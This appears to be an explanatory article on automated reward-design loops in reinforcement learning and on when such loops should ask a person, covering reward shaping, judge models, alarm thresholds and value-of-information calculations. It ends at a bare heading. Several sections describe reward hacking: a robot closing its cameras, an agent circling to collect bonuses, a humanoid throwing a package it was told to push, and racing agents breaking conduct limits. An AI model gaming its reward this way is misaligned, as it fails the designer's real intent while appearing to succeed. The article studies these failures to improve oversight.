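# When an Automated Reward Refinement Loop Should Stop and Ask a Human

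## What a reward refinement loop does and where a person can enter it

In a reward refinement loop, software proposes a reward, trains a system on it, evaluates the result, revises the reward and repeats. Researchers build these loops because good rewards are hard to write by hand, and the loops can run for many rounds with little or no human input. Some questions still need a person, because the reward is meant to capture what the designer wanted. The loop's builder therefore has to decide when it should pause for human judgement, what it should ask, and when further questions are no longer worth asking.

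### Rewards and their flaws

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Developers also train language models this way, with a piece of text as the action and a score for that text as the reward.

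In many tasks, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else matches what the designer wants, but it is often hard to learn from because an untrained agent may almost never succeed. Designers therefore add partial credit for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping, which can introduce errors. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write rewards for a task in a tiny grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Even for this task, 53% of the experts wrote rewards that failed to encode it.

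Booth and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts' habit of rating how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up. In a made-up example, a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends fed, 0.5 for each step hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for each step both hungry and thirsty. Each rating looks sensible. Over 200 steps, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water might spend 80 steps fed, 60 walking to the water hungry and thirsty, and 60 walking back hungry but not thirsty, for a total of 80 − 60 + 30 = 50. An agent that never eats but stays beside the water, and is thirsty a tenth of the time, gets 90 − 20 = 70.

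Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted. In a well-known example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats from earlier work, a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to the misspecified task, not the learning algorithm. If that is right, a stronger algorithm will not fix the problem and may find the loophole sooner.

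How common are the loopholes? *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy reward, meaning the stand-in that the agent trains on, is safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant. (The theorem sets aside proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.) That is a result about what is possible, and it leaves open how much damage a given training run will do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) works with a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, on the true reward, than a reference policy:

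$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy for the proxy $\tilde r$. The definition suits a loop because the previous round's policy can serve as the reference. But checking it requires the true reward, which for many tasks exists only as somebody's judgement.

### One turn of the cycle

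Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a loop for simulated robots that later methods use as their point of comparison. One round of it has five steps:

1. Propose. The language model GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate rewards as short Python programs.
2. Train. Reinforcement learning produces a policy for each candidate that runs without errors.
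3. Evaluate. A fixed score, the fitness function, measures how well each policy does the task itself.
4. Diagnose. Software records how each component of the best reward moved during training, along with the fitness score, and sets the figures out as text. Ma and colleagues call this text the reward reflection.
5. Revise. GPT-4 reads the best reward together with the reflection and writes 16 new candidates.

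A search lasts five rounds and produces 80 candidate rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each environment. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When the researchers reduced the diagnosis to the fitness score alone, average performance on one of the two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%, presumably because a single number doesn't show which part of the reward is at fault.

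Step 3 implicitly assumes that Eureka has a fitness function somebody trusts, and this assumption matters most for human involvement. The benchmarks supplied one for these tasks, but Ma and colleagues concede that such a score may not fully match human intent and that open-ended tasks may lack one altogether. They tested whether the score missed part of human intent on a humanoid that was learning to run. A person replaced the automatic reflection with written remarks on the behaviour, and 20 people new to the project then compared videos of the resulting runner and the one from the fully automatic loop. A large majority preferred the runner shaped by human remarks, which was a bit slower but had a steadier gait. The fitness function had measured something real but missed part of what people cared about.

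### Loops that rewrite code and loops that retrain a model

Eureka is one of a family of loops that revise the reward as readable code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), another early member, also turns a task description into reward code and trains on it. When it runs interactively, it shows a user a video of the result after every training cycle and asks for comments, which go into the prompt for the next version. Eureka in its standard form never asks for human input. Neither method has a trigger, that is, a measured signal that makes the loop ask a person.

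Later work on reward code has mostly tried to reduce the computation the search needs or improve its method. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that tests a revised reward before starting a training run. It keeps recordings of earlier successes and failures, computes the average reward per step that the new code would give each one, and checks whether the successes score higher than the failures. If too few do, CARD skips training and sends the code back for revision. CARD makes one language-model query per round for two rounds, while Eureka makes 16 per round for five.

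*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation, which is that Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round and discards the rest of the history. RF-Agent stores every reward in a tree and chooses which to develop further by weighing its past scores against how rarely the search has visited it. Early rewards on hard tasks often all score close to zero, so the choice also uses the language model's own estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on 17 control tasks. Both CARD and RF-Agent improve the search for rewards, but CARD still needs to know which attempts succeeded and RF-Agent still needs an evaluation score, so neither settles what to do when the measure of success is itself in doubt.

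The other family of loops uses a reward model, a trained model that scores outputs or behaviour, instead of editable reward code. The reward model usually learns to score from comparisons, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better. People can make these comparisons, but in an automated loop most come from a judge, a language or vision-language model prompted to evaluate outputs in a person's place.

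The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that A wins the comparison is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If the judge picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. This adjustment is larger than the one training would make if the judge picked A, because a win for B is less expected.

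In each turn of this loop, the current policy produces outputs, the judge compares pairs of them, the reward model trains on the verdicts, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The next turn starts with new outputs from the updated policy. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) point out in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on the data it learned from and still yield a policy that falls far short of the best one, mainly because training moves the policy towards outputs unlike those in the data. The loop repeats to address that shift with comparisons of the new outputs, but this doesn't correct errors in the judge, which each round of labels passes on to the reward model.

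### Where a person can enter

A person can first enter the loop when writing the task description, and better wording there can save a good deal of training. Xie and colleagues contrast telling a robot to clean up a desk with telling it to pick up the items and put them in the drawer below. The intent is the same, but the longer instruction contains intermediate goals that make learning easier. But a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to say that it should pull the handle and leave the edge of the door alone. People often notice such gaps only when they see the wrong behaviour.

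A person can enter the loop after training by writing a critique of the robot's behaviour. In one of Xie and colleagues' trials, a simulated four-legged robot told to lie down settled into the wrong orientation. A one-sentence critique describing the correct orientation of its torso fixed the next version. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of critique raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% in the best case. The gain was smaller when the first reward was poor, so critique depends on a reasonable starting reward. The researchers wrote the feedback themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves, so their results show that a good critique can repair a reward but are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would write one.

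A comparison is easier for a person to give because it requires no vocabulary or theory of what went wrong. The answer can go directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, but it shows only which of two options the person prefers, not why. A person can also choose among several candidates. Eureka keeps the reward with the highest fitness score, but where that score is suspect, a person could watch the top few policies and pick one. Another option is for the person to supply a candidate. When Ma and colleagues replaced the first round's output with a human-written reward, the final result beat both the human reward and the one Eureka produced unaided on every task they tried, even where the human reward was weak.

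The last point where a person can enter the loop is final approval, before anyone uses the result. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude, its model, diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. An approval step guards against releasing a bad result, but it comes too late to save the computing time a flawed reward has already used.

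### Scarce attention and three separate decisions

Each of these ways into the loop takes someone's time, which matters more as the rest of the work takes less effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from staff without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's account, the figure rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising would have about an hour and 25 minutes for each agent workday.

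Human supervision is also still needed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in figures from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. These figures cover research work in general, not reward design specifically, but a reward loop relies on the same people.

Using that time well involves three decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to interrupt now or carry on, which case to show the person, and when to stop asking for good. In the cube-stacking trial, Xie and colleagues fixed all three in advance. The loop paused after each training cycle, showed the latest policy, and finished after two rounds of feedback. That design is reasonable for an experiment, but it would waste the person's time in a loop that runs all week.

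Problems arise when a method for one decision is used for another. Suppose a loop ranks its unlabelled comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty and sends the top one to a person. It will pick a comparison even when no answer could change what the loop does next, so the ranking doesn't establish that the interruption is worthwhile. A budget of 500 questions guarantees that the loop will stop asking, but the 500th question may be worthless, or the 501st may be the one that would have exposed a bad reward.

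The decision to stop for good also depends on what kind of uncertainty remains. More labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation, such as people disagreeing. A Bradley-Terry prediction of 50% can reflect either. The reward model may not have been trained on any pairs like this one, in which case a few labels could resolve the uncertainty. Or it may have been trained on many, with people split evenly between the faster runner and the steadier one. A loop that asks a person whenever the prediction is near 50% will keep asking about those two runners for as long as it runs.

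## How loops fail without a person and what the training run shows

A loop that never asks a human may still produce a good reward, so the case for interrupting it depends on what goes wrong when nobody checks. A few research groups have run loops with and without a person, or have recorded where they had to step in. They also tested several signals from training runs that could trigger a request for human input, and most of these signals fail in ways a designer can predict.

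### A racing loop with and without a person

The most direct comparison uses Gran Turismo 7, a racing video game. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked for an agent that would win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. They kept the instruction vague on purpose and gave the loop no fitness function.

Each run had four rounds. In a round, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter picked the five that looked most promising, and the system trained an agent on each of the five. GPT-4.1 then acted as judge. It compared all ten pairs of agents, using video and driving data, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote comments on its driving, which went into the prompt for the next round. (An appendix counts only 20 rewards per run, which fits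 five per round and not ten, so the filter may have had less to choose from than the design suggests.)

The researchers ran this version ten times. In another ten runs, a language model's description of the driving replaced the researcher's comments. In a third set of ten, the researcher commented, but the system wrote and trained only one reward per round, much as Text2Reward does.

To grade the final agents, the researchers started each one in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They set limits on how long an agent could touch other cars and how long it could be off the course. The limits were the worst figures among five copies of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward experts had designed by hand. All 10 final agents from the version with human comments stayed within the limits, compared with 3 of 10 from the version with the model's descriptions. If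 the two versions were equally reliable, a gap at least that wide would occur about three times in a thousand (Fisher's exact test).

The version with one reward per round succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for the loop without a person, although its search trained only a fifth as many agents. One set of human comments per round seems to have helped more than training five times as many agents, though ten runs each are too few to be sure. The automatic loop did produce one agent out of ten that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, compared with three out of ten for the full version with human comments. Its problem was that most of its runs broke the conduct limits.

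The experiment probably overstates the need for a person today. The model that wrote the automatic descriptions had instructions to stay objective and not judge whether behaviour was good or bad, while the researcher could say outright what was wrong. The experiment therefore compares criticism with description as much as a person with a machine. The only commentator was also an author who knew the system well. The models are also old, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). A current model allowed to criticise might close much of the gap.

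### Why a good judge did not save the loop

To check whether the judge picked the right agents, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues took ten random rounds from the runs with human comments and asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents without knowing which reward had produced them. People agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 74.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the driving data, the judge had only video, as the people did, and its agreement with them fell to 63.0%. The same judge would have been much less useful in a task without such data.

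The judge still can't account for the gap between 10 and 3, because both versions used it the same way, to choose the best of five agents. The versions differed in the remarks about what to change next. A high agreement rate on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the loop can run without a person. The researchers also measured agreement only on agents from runs with human comments, and the judge may do worse on the stranger driving an unsupervised loop produces.

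The filter that picked five rewards out of ten is another candidate for a trigger. It used the trajectory alignment coefficient, which works like CARD's check before training but replaces known successes and failures with the judge's stored comparisons. A new reward agrees with a comparison if it gives the preferred recording the higher average reward per step. If it agrees with $P$ of $n$ comparisons, the coefficient is

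$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

A reward that agrees with every comparison scores 1, one that agrees with none scores −1, and a random one scores about 0. Agreement on 8 out of 10 gives 0.6.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent only after about 100 comparisons. With fewer, it was not clearly better than guessing. Their runs collected ten comparisons per round, so the filter had none to use in the first round and 30 in the last. In a loop that short, calling a person before training whenever the coefficient is low would interrupt people more or less at random.

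The rewards show more clearly what the person contributed. The researchers examined 200 of them, and every one contained terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and moving forward. When they adjusted only the weights on the terms, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one the loop had found. GPT-4o could evidently identify what matters in a race, and the rewards differed mainly in the weights they gave the terms. Retuning the weights of two poor rewards improved both, but in one case the agent gained places and also collided more. The instruction to be sporting does not specify how many extra collisions are acceptable for each place gained.

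### Tasks where automation was enough

By contrast, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where success is easy to check, and it treats a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. Most of the tasks are grid-world puzzles such as DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, and an agent trains on it for a 500-episode trial. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, the model receives the results with a written diagnosis and revises the reward, up to three times. A fresh agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

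Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved DoorKey-8×8 2.3% of the time. The model's first reward raised that to 58.3%, and refinement raised it to 97.6%, with no person involved. In one run, the first reward gave a small bonus for each step the agent held the key before opening the door, and the trial agent succeeded 29% of the time. The model removed the bonus and added rewards for new milestones, and the final agent reached 99%.

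Most of the improvement that a reader would credit to the detectors may come from a list of common mistakes that somebody writes once, before the loop starts. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numbers from the trial, success on DoorKey-8×8 was 68.6%. When they added such a list, but no diagnosis of the reward at hand, it was 87.6%. On KeyCorridor, a harder search for a hidden key, the same two conditions gave 11.5% and 70.7%, and the full method, which includes the diagnosis, gave 86.7%. On both tasks, the difference between the list condition and the full method is too small for ten runs to confirm.

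Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, go further and remove the human-made success measure. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a written description of the machine and the goal, and language models derive both the performance metrics and the reward from it. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. They also report that the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the search several times to find a good one. Doing without a person therefore takes more computing time. It also means that a requirement the user forgot to put in the description will be missing from both the metrics and the reward.

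Claims that one loop matches another call for some caution. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper from October, points out that these methods differ in their implementation, their test tasks and the feedback they assume. When it compared several of them on equal budgets for feedback and training, a combination of a few simple design choices beat all the earlier methods it evaluated.

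*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) is more useful here because it records, task by task, where a person had to help. It uses reward machines, which divide a task into stages and reward the agent for moving from one stage to the next. One model writes the reward machine and another criticises it, and a person can take over as critic in any round.

| Task | Did a person step in? | What the person contributed |
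|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | No | Only a check that the result was correct |
| BlockedUnlockPickup (move a ball, fetch a key, open a door, pick up a box) | No | |
| Craftium (find a diamond in a Minecraft-like world) | No | |
| XLand-MiniGrid (1,000 generated puzzles) | No | A language model checked the results |
| UnlockPickup (the same puzzle without the ball) | Yes | Pointed out that the agent might drop the key |
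| KeyCorridor | Yes | Suggested rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Meta-World (robot-arm tasks) | Yes, on all of them | Rescaled rewards, because the arm grasped objects without moving them |

A task's difficulty did not reliably predict whether it needed human help. UnlockPickup needed help, but BlockedUnlockPickup, a harder version of the same task, did not, and neither did the long search for a diamond. If a designer cannot tell in advance which tasks will need a person, the loop has to detect the need from the training run.

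### Thresholds for tasks with a success test

Wang and colleagues publish the exact conditions for their diagnoses. Their loop sends the warnings back to the language model, but a designer could use the same conditions to decide when to ask a human.

| Warning | Condition in the trial run | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% | Tasks with a success test |
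| Weak shaping | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% | Tasks with a success test |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, and an improvement of less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes | Tasks with a success test and long trials |
| Declining return | Average return in the second half below 90% of the first half | Locomotion |
| Stagnant return | The two halves differ by less than 5% | Locomotion |

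The reward-hacking rule applies when the success rate is below 20% but the mean reward is above 0.5. Reaching the goal gives a reward of about 1, so an agent that succeeds this rarely gets less than about 0.2 from it, and at least about 0.3 must come from bonuses. The rule works well for cases like one reward on DoorKey-8×8 that gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this bonus and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

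The warning can also flag an agent that is learning properly. The refined reward that took one DoorKey run to 99% gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door. Suppose a trial agent has mastered both steps but reaches the goal only a tenth of the time. Its mean reward is about 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, which sets off the warning, although the agent only needs more practice.

When Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking detector, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They suspect that false alarms had been prompting needless revisions. They may be right, but the results are noisy. In the same experiment, switching off the plateau warning lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could never have fired, because it needs more than 1,000 episodes and the trials lasted 500. Since the result fell 53 points after the removal of a rule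 that did nothing, a gain of about 30 points over three runs is weak evidence that the detector did harm.

The weak-shaping rule triggers when an agent earns almost no reward and almost never succeeds. Without it, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 93% to 64%, again over three runs. The rule cannot distinguish bonuses that are too small from bonuses that the agent never reaches, and small bonuses seem to be an unusual fault. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 rewards by hand and found that weak shaping was the main problem in one. In 23 it was too much easy reward, and in 17 it was the model's mistakes about the environment or its programming interface. A person called in by this rule will therefore probably find a fault other than weak shaping.

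The plateau rule has the opposite problem, because it never fired in the standard trials. A designer who shortens trials to save computing time can disable a trigger without noticing. Short trials also make the other readings less reliable. Average success across three tasks was 62% with 300-episode trials, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800.

All of these rules depend on a meaningful success rate. Wang and colleagues also tried their loop on two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which earn reward at every step for moving forward and have no success condition. The software recorded every episode as a failure, even though the mean reward on these tasks can reach about 2,000. The reward-hacking warning went off in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, the loop ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained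 on the environment's ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes.

For such tasks, the researchers substituted the last two rules in the table. These rules ended the false alarms but did not help Hopper, whose return was 472 with a shorter final training run. Hopper mainly needed longer training, which revising the reward cannot provide. If the loop had sent its alarms to a person, that person would have answered the same mistaken question every round. A success rate of exactly zero alongside a high and rising reward is a good reason to check whether the success test can be passed.

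### Stalled progress

Another approach is to ignore what the reward says about success and ask for help when learning stops. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a trigger of this kind called SPARQ. It tracks a measure of progress $J$, such as the average return or the distance to the goal, and asks a question when

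$$\Delta J_t < -\epsilon \quad \text{or} \quad J \text{ has not improved for } P \text{ steps}$$

provided that some of the question budget is left and a cooldown since the last question has run out. The researchers suggest setting the patience $P$ to one or two times the length of a typical episode. They set the threshold $\epsilon$ from the drops seen early in training, at the 5th to 10th percentile of their size, and adjust the cooldown until the rate of questions fits the budget.

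In the test, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube, and a simulated helper supplied the right action when asked. The arm succeeded 61% of the time without help. With SPARQ, it succeeded 100% of the time and used 13.2% of the question budget, about half of what asking at every step used. But asking at random also gave 100%, with 12.6% of the budget.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any moment. The settings may have contributed too. If the threshold is at the 5th percentile of early drops, 95% of those drops would have been large enough to trigger it. The cooldown would then determine when most questions are sent, regardless of progress. A stall may still be a good time to ask, but this experiment gives no evidence that it is better than a random time.

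A lack of improvement is also ambiguous. An agent that succeeds every time cannot improve, so it meets the condition just as an agent stuck at 10% success does. SPARQ still asked occasional questions after the arm had mastered the task, and the researchers propose stopping questions once success has stayed above a set level for a while. That fix works for picking up cubes, but in a loop whose success measure is wrong, it would stop the questions when the agent had perfected the wrong behaviour.

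### High success with the instructions ignored

The most worrying failures set off none of these alarms, because the numbers look good. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a goal. With rewards from Eureka, the package reached the goal 95% of the time, but the robot threw it there. GPT-4.1 rated videos of the behaviour against the instruction, and the average score, which the paper calls alignment, was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

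Their own system, RDA, repairs such failures without a person. It splits the instruction into subtasks, and GPT-5 analyzes recordings and scores each subtask as failed, partly done or done. In one round, GPT-5 detected that the robot was leaning its torso on the box instead of using both hands. The next reward gave credit for forward motion only while both hands touched the box. Over the search, alignment on the package task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and the robot still delivered the package. On this task and one other, adding the analysis of recordings to a Eureka-style loop raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

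RDA uses its scores to choose and revise rewards, but has no threshold for asking a person to review them. A designer could add one, such as a rule that escalates when success is above 0.8 and alignment is below 0.5. That rule would send Eureka's results to a person on two of the 16 tasks: the package task, and one in which a robot arm stands a peg upright, where success was 1.00 and alignment was 0.46.

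The judge also makes mistakes. On a basketball task, RDA's agents got a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but a success rate of 0.00. The top rating is supposed to mean the robot achieved every goal, so the two measures contradict each other. Lee and colleagues observed that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it at the basket, which suggests that the judge was wrong. Eureka's agents scored lower on alignment, at 0.50, but succeeded a third of the time. A loop that trusted the judge would have preferred RDA's agents, which never succeeded. It is safer to escalate whenever success and alignment differ widely, whichever is higher.

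### Faults the loop can repair and doubts it cannot settle

A loop can repair its own reward when it has a reliable way to tell whether the repair worked. In DoorKey, it is clear whether the agent reached the goal, so if a revision makes things worse, the next trial will show it. Faults of this kind include a flood of easy reward, a misread interface and a badly sized bonus, as well as those that people fixed in ARM-FM, such as the forgotten case of the dropped key. GPT-4o wrote the ARM-FM rewards, and a stronger model might have debugged them as well as a person did. For such faults, it makes sense to let the loop use up its attempts before asking a person for help.

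Some failures have causes other than the reward. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, no method solved BlockedUnlockPickup more than 0.8% of the time, and hand-written rewards did no better than automatic ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues solved the same puzzle by using a different learning algorithm and giving the agent a description of its current stage. If a loop is stuck like this, asking a person which of two failing agents is better will waste their time. The loop should instead ask an engineer about the algorithm, the length of training or what the agent can observe.

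The loop does need a person's judgement when the measure of success is itself in doubt. There may be no measure, as with sportsmanship, or two that conflict, as with the package and the basketball. More training doesn't help, because the agent will only get better at whichever measure the loop uses. A stronger judge can help when the instruction already contains the answer. The humanoid was instructed to push the package and keep contact, so a model that watched the video could identify throwing it as wrong. But the racing instruction doesn't specify how many collisions are acceptable, so no judge can determine that from it.

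A person can give the loop a measure or a limit to reuse, rather than a verdict on one agent. To grade their racing agents, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues measured sportsmanship by two numbers, the seconds in contact with other cars and the seconds off the course, and chose a limit for each. They kept those numbers out of the search. A loop that had them could have rejected offending agents in every round without asking again, so requesting a measure or a limit can save many later interruptions. But the new numbers are also proxies, and an agent could stay within both limits while still blocking its rivals in ways that any racing driver would call unsporting.

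## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

Even when it takes a person to settle a doubt, the answer is worth having only if it could change what the loop does next. Decision theorists measure an answer's worth by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer before deciding is expected to improve the decision.

The idea is much older than reward learning. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first setting it out in detail in 1961 (*Value of Information*, 2017). *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, and lists Ronald Howard (1966) among those who developed it. Health economists now use the method to decide which medical research to pay for. Ecologists have used it to work out when to stop monitoring and act, according to *Using social values in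 the prioritization of research*.

### Perfect and imperfect answers

Suppose the loop must choose an action $a$, such as which reward to train on next, without knowing some fact $\theta$, such as which reward the designer would endorse. The payoff is $U(a,\theta)$. Without asking anyone, the loop can do no better than the action with the highest expected payoff. If somebody revealed $\theta$ first, it could pick the best action in every case. The gap between the two is the expected value of perfect information:

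$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

People give imperfect answers, so the loop also needs the expected value of sample information. For each answer $y$ that the person might give, it works out what it would then believe and do, and it weights the resulting payoffs by how likely each answer is:

$$\text{EVSI} = E_y\left[\max_a E_\theta\left[U(a,\theta) \mid y\right]\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

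A question's net benefit is the value of its answer minus the cost of asking. The loop should ask the question with the highest net benefit, and keep asking only while that figure is above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that no answer can be worth more than a perfect one. If even a perfect answer would be worth less than it costs, the loop can therefore skip the longer calculation.

For example, a loop might have two candidate rewards, A and B, with a 70% probability that the designer wants A. Choosing the right reward is worth 100 and choosing the wrong one is worth 0. Without asking, the loop would train on A, which has an expected value of 70. A perfect answer would raise the expected value to 100, so the answer is worth 30.

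Now suppose the loop can ask a person who is right 80% of the time, whichever reward is correct. The person will say A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the probability that A is correct then rises to 90%. Otherwise the person will say B, and the probability that B is correct rises to 63%, so the loop switches to B. Since the loop follows the person's answer in both cases, it will be right 80% of the time and its expected value is 80, which makes the answer worth 10.

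If the person is right only 70% of the time, an answer of B lowers the loop's belief in A to 50%. Switching to B is then no better than staying with A, so the expected value is still 70 and the answer is worth nothing. With payoffs like these, the value of an answer is 100 times the amount by which the person's accuracy exceeds the loop's confidence, or zero if it doesn't.

A loop that assigns A a 95% probability will therefore calculate that asking the person who is right 80% of the time has no value, because an answer of B would lower that probability only to 83% and the loop would still train on A. The formula takes the loop's probability as given, so the result is the same even if nothing justifies the 95%.

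A question can still be worth asking when the loop is confident. Suppose that training on A when B is correct has a payoff of −1,000 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. A loop that is 95% sure of A now expects 95 − 50 = 45 from going ahead without asking. If it asks the person who is right 80% of the time and follows the answer, it expects 70, so the question is now worth 25 instead of nothing.

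A loop that judges questions one at a time can also miss questions that are worth asking together. If it is 70% confident in A, asking one person who is right 70% of the time adds nothing, so it would never ask the first question. But asking two such people who err independently raises the expected value from 70 to 78.4, because the loop can switch to B when both say B.

### How much an answer teaches and how much it is worth

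Many systems that learn rewards from people choose their questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward from an answer, whether or not any decision changes. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* credits Dennis Lindley with first measuring experiments this way. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use it to teach robots from comparisons. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the robot has to learn the weights $\omega$. If $Q$ is a question and $q$ the person's answer, the information gain is

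$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(\omega) - E_q\left[H(\omega \mid q, Q)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The same quantity can also be written as

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - E_\omega\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right]$$

which is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. A question that shows the same video twice scores zero, since the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can only guess.

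The payoffs $U$ appear nowhere in these formulas. Applied to the two candidate rewards, with the original payoffs of 100 and 0, the two measures come apart:

| Loop's belief in A | Person is right | Information gain | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% of the time | 0.88 bits | 30 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.24 bits | 10 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.10 bits | 0 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.29 bits | 5 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.06 bits | 0 |

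Every answer in the table gives the loop some information, but two of them have no value. A perfect answer for the confident loop carries more information than the 80% person's answer for the doubtful one (0.29 bits against 0.24) but is worth half as much. So multiplying information gain by a fixed value per bit won't show how much an answer is worth.

Even a strong belief may not change a decision when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. A lecture from Linköping University gives the example of a sale that gains 50 if a certain condition holds and loses 200 if it doesn't. After a sample of ten, the probability that the condition holds is 79%. Selling still has an expected value of 50 × 0.79 − 200 × 0.21 = −2.5, against 0 for not selling. The decision before the sample was also not to sell, so this result had no value, whatever the seller learned about the condition.

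Information gain suits someone who wants to know the reward for its own sake. Jackson and colleagues applied value-of-information theory to estimates of HIV prevalence, where the decision is the estimate itself. If the penalty is the squared error, the value of new data is exactly the expected fall in variance, so reducing uncertainty is the whole aim. A developer who plans to reuse a reward model on tasks not yet chosen is in a similar position, unlike a loop that only has to pick its next reward.

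### Asking only about what separates the best policies

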